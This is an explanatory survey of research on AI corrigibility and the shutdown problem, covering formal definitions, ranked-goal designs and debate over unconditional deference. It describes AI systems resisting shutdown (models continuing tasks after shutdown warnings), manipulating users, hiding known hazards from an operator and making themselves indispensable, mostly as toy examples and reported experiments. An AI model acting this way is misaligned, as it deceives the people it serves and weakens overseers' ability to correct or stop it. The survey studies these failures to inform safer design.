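*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) formalizes part of this problem using a machine that acts, receives a request from a human, and then either keeps running or shuts down. One example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking. Continuing the conversation is worth +1 to half of its users and −1 to the other half, and ending it is worth 0. The chatbot can manipulate users into asking for the opposite of what is good for them.

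| What the chatbot does | If talking is good for the user | If talking is bad for the user | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the user alone and obeys | +1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Manipulates the user and obeys | 0 | −1 | −1/2 |
| Manipulates the user and does the opposite of what they ask | +1 | 0 | 1/2 |

In the formulas below, H is the human's request and S is what the machine does, and a 0 for either means "shut down". U is the value of the outcome to the human, U₀ is that value if the machine shuts down, and O is what the human can observe. P is a probability, E is an average, and a vertical bar means "given".

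- *Obedience*: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. The machine shuts down whenever the human asks. The "do" means that this must hold even for requests the human would not normally make.
- *Shutdown instructability*: the machine is obedient and also meets two further conditions. It ensures *vigilance*, meaning that if E[U | O] < E[U₀ | O], then H = 0, so the human asks for a shutdown whenever continuing looks worse on the available evidence. And it is *cautious*, meaning that E[U₀] ≥ 0, so shutting it down does no harm on average.
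- *Shutdown alignment*: if E[U | O] < E[U₀ | O], then S = 0. The machine shuts down whenever a vigilant human would ask it to, whether or not anyone does.
- *Non-obstruction*: E[U] ≥ E[U₀], and this stays true if the human's values change in any of a specified set of ways.

The second chatbot is obedient but not shutdown instructable, because the users who should end the conversation ask it to continue. The third is shutdown aligned but not obedient. It works out what is good for its users and ignores what they ask for.

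The third chatbot also fails the test of non-obstruction. Suppose its users change and now care only about getting their way. They gain 1 if it keeps talking when they want it to, and lose 1 if it keeps talking after they ask it to stop. The chatbot still acts on their old values, so half the time it keeps talking against their wishes, and the other half it stops. Their average payoff is −1/2, so they would be better off without it.

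A machine can pass that test and still do harm by making itself indispensable. Suppose a robot rewires the chemical plant so that running the plant with the robot is worth −6 and switching the robot off is worth −10 (invented figures). The operator can switch it off at any time but rightly leaves it on. Everyone was better off before the robot arrived, but only the caution condition excludes this case, since the robot is obedient, the operator is vigilant, and leaving the robot on is no worse than shutting it down.

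MCAS had a similar fault. It was obedient in that the cutout switches stopped it, but by then it had left the Ethiopian crew with an aircraft that pulled towards the ground.

### Obeying a supervisor who does not know

A machine can also keep someone uninformed without manipulating them. Suppose the warehouse robot always asks the operator before a pick and always stops when she tells it to, but never mentions the failing bracket. This example ignores the penalty for interrupting her. She approves every pick because she thinks 30% are hazardous and expects to gain 49 on average.

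If half of all picks are really hazardous, the true average is 0.5 × 430 − 0.5 × 840 = −205. She should be stopping the picks but isn't, so the robot is obedient but not shutdown instructable. The robot would have to correct her to ensure vigilance.

But if she is right about the 30%, the silent robot meets the whole definition. Vigilance depends only on what she can observe, and based on that, she should approve every pick. The robot then topples a stack or drops an item in 27% of picks. If it told her which racks were unsound, she would stop those picks and the average would rise from 49 to 301. Shutdown instructability therefore doesn't require a machine to share all its useful information.

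### Which definitions rule out harm

Carey and Everitt prove that a shutdown-instructable machine leaves the human, on average, at or above a neutral level of zero. The proof divides situations according to what the human can observe. Where continuing looks worse than stopping, the human asks for a shutdown and the machine obeys, which gives the same result as shutting down. In all other situations, continuing is at least as good as stopping. The average is therefore at least as high as it would be if the machine always shut down, and caution ensures that this shutdown average is zero or above.

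Shutdown alignment combined with caution gives the same guarantee without constant supervision. Obedience alone does not provide it, as the example of the second chatbot shows. Non-obstruction guarantees only that leaving the machine on is no worse than shutting it down.

Every shutdown-instructable machine is shutdown aligned. A machine is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change of values that leaves the human vigilant. This equivalence is the main argument for obedience over alignment, since an obedient machine remains useful to people who change their minds.

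All of these guarantees hold only on average, and they compare the machine's results with those of switching it off. At the plant, leaving the valve shut at high pressure already loses 10, so the caution condition can fail even if the robot does nothing wrong. The robot is then guaranteed only to do no worse, on average, than letting the tank burst. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that switching off a system that runs an electricity network could be dangerous, and suggest that a proper shutdown should hand control back responsibly.

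They also admit that their definition allows some manipulation. A machine could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, and a vigilant human would still let it continue.

Carey and Everitt's algorithm maximises a task reward subject to obedience, vigilance and caution, but checking the last two conditions requires knowing what is good for the human. A designer who could specify that could instead build a machine to pursue it directly. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations, such as AI advisers that debate a plan in front of the human, or a preference for small and reversible effects.

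### Five goals in a fixed order

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, the computer scientist Aran Nayebi proposes a different design, which gives the machine five separate goals.

| Rank | Goal | How the machine scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deference | +1 for asking and waiting, −1 for acting unasked or switching itself off |
| 2 | Access to the off switch | Loses points for changing the chance that the switch works |
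| 3 | Truthfulness | +1 if everything it says is true, −1 otherwise |
| 4 | Low impact | Loses points for changing a range of other measures, compared with doing nothing |
| 5 | The task | The value of the result, within fixed limits |

The machine multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. The gaps between the weights are large enough that a lower goal can never outweigh a higher one. In the file-deletion game, where running the code is worth between −5 and +5, weights of 38, 23, 22, 21 and 1 would be enough, provided that any real side effect lowers the fourth score by at least half a point. Acting without asking would lose 2 × 38 = 76 points on deference. The most it could gain on truthfulness, impact and the task together is 44 + 21 + 10 = 75. (It can gain nothing on the second goal, because asking leaves the switch alone.)

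Nayebi proves that in one round of the off-switch game with private information, the best policy for such a machine is always to ask, leave the switch alone, tell the truth and keep its impact low, and to pursue the task only after meeting these requirements. This holds whatever each side knows and even if the human makes mistakes. Garber and colleagues' examples, in which a machine asks a better-informed user fewer questions, therefore don't apply to this one.

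*The Oversight Game* points out that the design doesn't require the robot to be uncertain about what people want. A robot that has learned everything about its owner still scores higher by waiting for her answer, so the design avoids the problem of fully updated deference.

The result is less surprising than it sounds, because the designer rewards the machine directly for waiting. It shows that the machine will defer, but not that deferring benefits anyone. Nayebi proves that neither implies the other, as the file-deletion game can illustrate. If a user on version 1.0 approves everything, an assistant that always asks loses 1 point on average. An assistant that runs legacy code without asking is not corrigible, but it averages 7/4 points. To prove that the human benefits, Nayebi has to add Carey and Everitt's assumptions of vigilance and caution.

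### Learned goals and longer games

A real machine would have to learn the five goals and would get them slightly wrong. Nayebi shows that the chance of a violation is at most a constant times the total error, where the constant depends on the gaps between the weights. With the weights above, the constant is about 3.1, so with a total error of 0.1 points, the chance that the machine acts unasked, lies or causes a side effect could be as high as 31%. Wider gaps reduce the constant, but larger weights magnify any error in the scores they multiply.

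The theorem for many rounds also covers machines that build other machines, as long as these inherit the same goals, but its guarantees are weak. It measures the loss of human control on a scale from 0 to 1. Even if the machine never violates a rule, the theorem allows up to about a 61% chance of coming close to 1 in one round, and 95% in ten. The actual risk may be much lower, but the theorem doesn't show that. As written, its guarantee of benefit to the human also requires the worst safe round to be worth at least as much as the best possible round, which hardly any real task would satisfy.

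Nayebi also considers an attacker who rewrites the machine's goals. No program can decide, for every possible altered machine, whether that machine will ever break the rules, but checking its behavior over a limited number of steps is feasible.

### What always asking gives up

In the file-deletion game without messages, always asking scores 3/4 of a point less on average than the best policy, or 1.5 points less for each run in which the best policy would not ask. Suppose that in one of every 1,000 such runs, the assistant makes a serious mistake that the user would have stopped if asked. Always asking is then better on average if such a mistake loses more than 1,500 points, as much as 300 computer crashes. Few scripts could do that much damage, but one that erased a company's only records might.

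The loss from keeping the human in control can also fall to zero. In Nayebi's version of the game, the assistant can send messages, so it can tell the user which code it wrote and let the user decide. Its reason to tell the user comes from the task, which is its lowest-ranked goal. Truthfulness alone is not enough, because an assistant that stays silent says nothing false and still gets the full truthfulness score.

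This matters if the designer specified the task incorrectly. An assistant rewarded only for running code would have a reason to ask for approval without mentioning that the code might crash. Nayebi relies on the low-impact goal to block true but misleading statements that lead to irreversible results. Such a statement might get through if people can repair the damage it leads to.

Waiting is much more harmful when nobody can answer in time. Auto GCAS saved the unconscious student because it didn't wait for his permission. A system that put deference first would have waited until the jet hit the ground. This problem doesn't arise in Nayebi's game because the human always replies instantly.

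In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that technical proposals of this general kind impose a high "safety tax" on performance. He thinks the right response to a shutdown request depends on the circumstances, and he questions the evidence that machines will resist. In one experiment he describes, three of thirteen models kept solving maths problems in 88% to 95% of runs after a warning that their next request would shut them down. In later tests at Google DeepMind, such resistance disappeared when the instructions either explained how to comply or said that the model was being shut down because a more capable system would replace it. The models may have been missing information rather than trying to survive.

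Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, tries to avoid the tax by changing how a machine evaluates its actions. The machine predicts how much reward each action would bring if it could block any correction without losing reward, and then picks the action with the highest prediction, looking only one step ahead. Actually blocking a correction adds nothing to that prediction, so the machine has no reason to do it. The method worked in simple grid worlds and with language models, where it was implemented through prompts.

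### Corrigibility as the only goal

Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, propose giving the machine no separate task. Its only goal would be to help its *principal*, the person or group in charge, to understand, direct and correct it. It would carry out tasks because giving orders is one way people correct it. A machine that also had the goal of curing cancer would have a reason to resist being switched off before it had finished. Potham and Harms also hope that a nearly corrigible machine would help people fix its remaining flaws, but nobody has yet shown this.

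Several of the short stories that illustrate the idea involve private information. In one, a robot finds a fridge door open and doesn't know whether its owner left it open on purpose. If the robot closes the door wrongly, the owner can open it again and warm the food later, but if it leaves the door open wrongly, the food spoils for good. So it closes the door and tells the owner. This rule is useful for small overrides, but it doesn't help with the valve, where both mistakes are irreversible.

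In another story, a machine finds that its factory is building up a toxic by-product that could kill people. It expects the principal to ignore the danger, but it still reports the danger and the options to him. It leaves the decision to him, and the people at risk have no say in it.

In the most troubling story, the principal orders the machine to kill a burglar. The machine warns that killing him is irreversible and suggests disabling him instead, but obeys when the principal insists. Potham and Harms count this as correct behaviour for a corrigible machine. They count it as a failure if the machine refuses to write a pamphlet denying the Holocaust, or if it accidentally discovers a chemical weapon and keeps this secret.

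They also want certification for principals, audits, and technical limits that block some harmful actions whatever the principal orders. But someone has to decide what those limits are, and something has to recognise when an order crosses them, so the design no longer avoids moral judgement entirely. In an interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin, Harms called the agenda "extremely dangerous" and said slowing down AI development would be much wiser, if possible.

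### Should deference be unconditional?

The main objection to unconditional deference, as the burglar story shows, is that a robot would obey a murderer as readily as anyone else. Rulers have always depended on soldiers and officials who might refuse an order, and perfectly obedient machines would remove that check. An honest commander can also be wrong. The robot would obey a plant operator who doesn't believe its gas warning just as it would obey one with good reason to open the valve. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate principals, from a submissive one, which follows anyone's instructions, even malicious ones. It considers combining corrigibility with ethical limits an unsolved problem.

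Defenders of deference reply that a machine must already have good judgement to decide when to disobey. It has to recognise bad orders, detect when people are lying to it, and know the limits of its own information. Its designers would have much less need to correct it if they could verify these abilities, but if they can't, its refusals may be as mistaken as the orders.

But unconditional obedience also requires some trust. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) observes that a corrigible superintelligence would be accepting constraints it could overcome. Either it values those constraints, which means its designers have already given it the right values, or it is held by a safeguard that works however capable it is, which nobody knows how to build. The paper leaves open whether such a machine might decide for itself that people's trust was worth keeping.

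The defenders' argument is stronger against letting a machine override people than against letting it refuse their orders. Refusing to kill a burglar takes far less judgement than running a police force, and after a mistaken refusal the principal can usually still act without the machine. A designer can therefore let a machine refuse orders to act but require it to obey orders to stop, roughly as Anthropic's constitution does.

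This compromise is weaker if the machine must also accept every correction, because a bad commander can retrain it until it no longer refuses. Protection against that commander then depends on who has the authority to change the machine and whether anyone else can block the change.

A machine's moral rules may themselves endanger people. D’Alessandro, in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, argues that safety should take priority over morality when a catastrophe is possible. He gives four reasons:

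- People can usually reverse a safety measure, but not human extinction.
- The morally best act may not be the best one overall, because people also have other reasons for what they do.
- There may be no objective moral truths for the machine to follow.
- People may be entitled to defend humanity even against a being that is morally better than they are.

He adds that nobody could be sure a machine was acting on the right morality. Its designers would have to choose the right rules and train the machine on them, and the machine would have to apply them correctly and approximate them well in hard cases. If each of these four steps had an independent 90% chance of success (an invented figure), the chance that all four succeeded would be about 66%.

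D'Alessandro limits this conclusion to catastrophic risks, so it doesn't settle what the robot at the valve should do. The conclusion also supports safety rather than obedience. If a commander ordered a machine to release a deadly virus, refusing would be safer and morally better, and the machine could refuse while still letting people switch it off.
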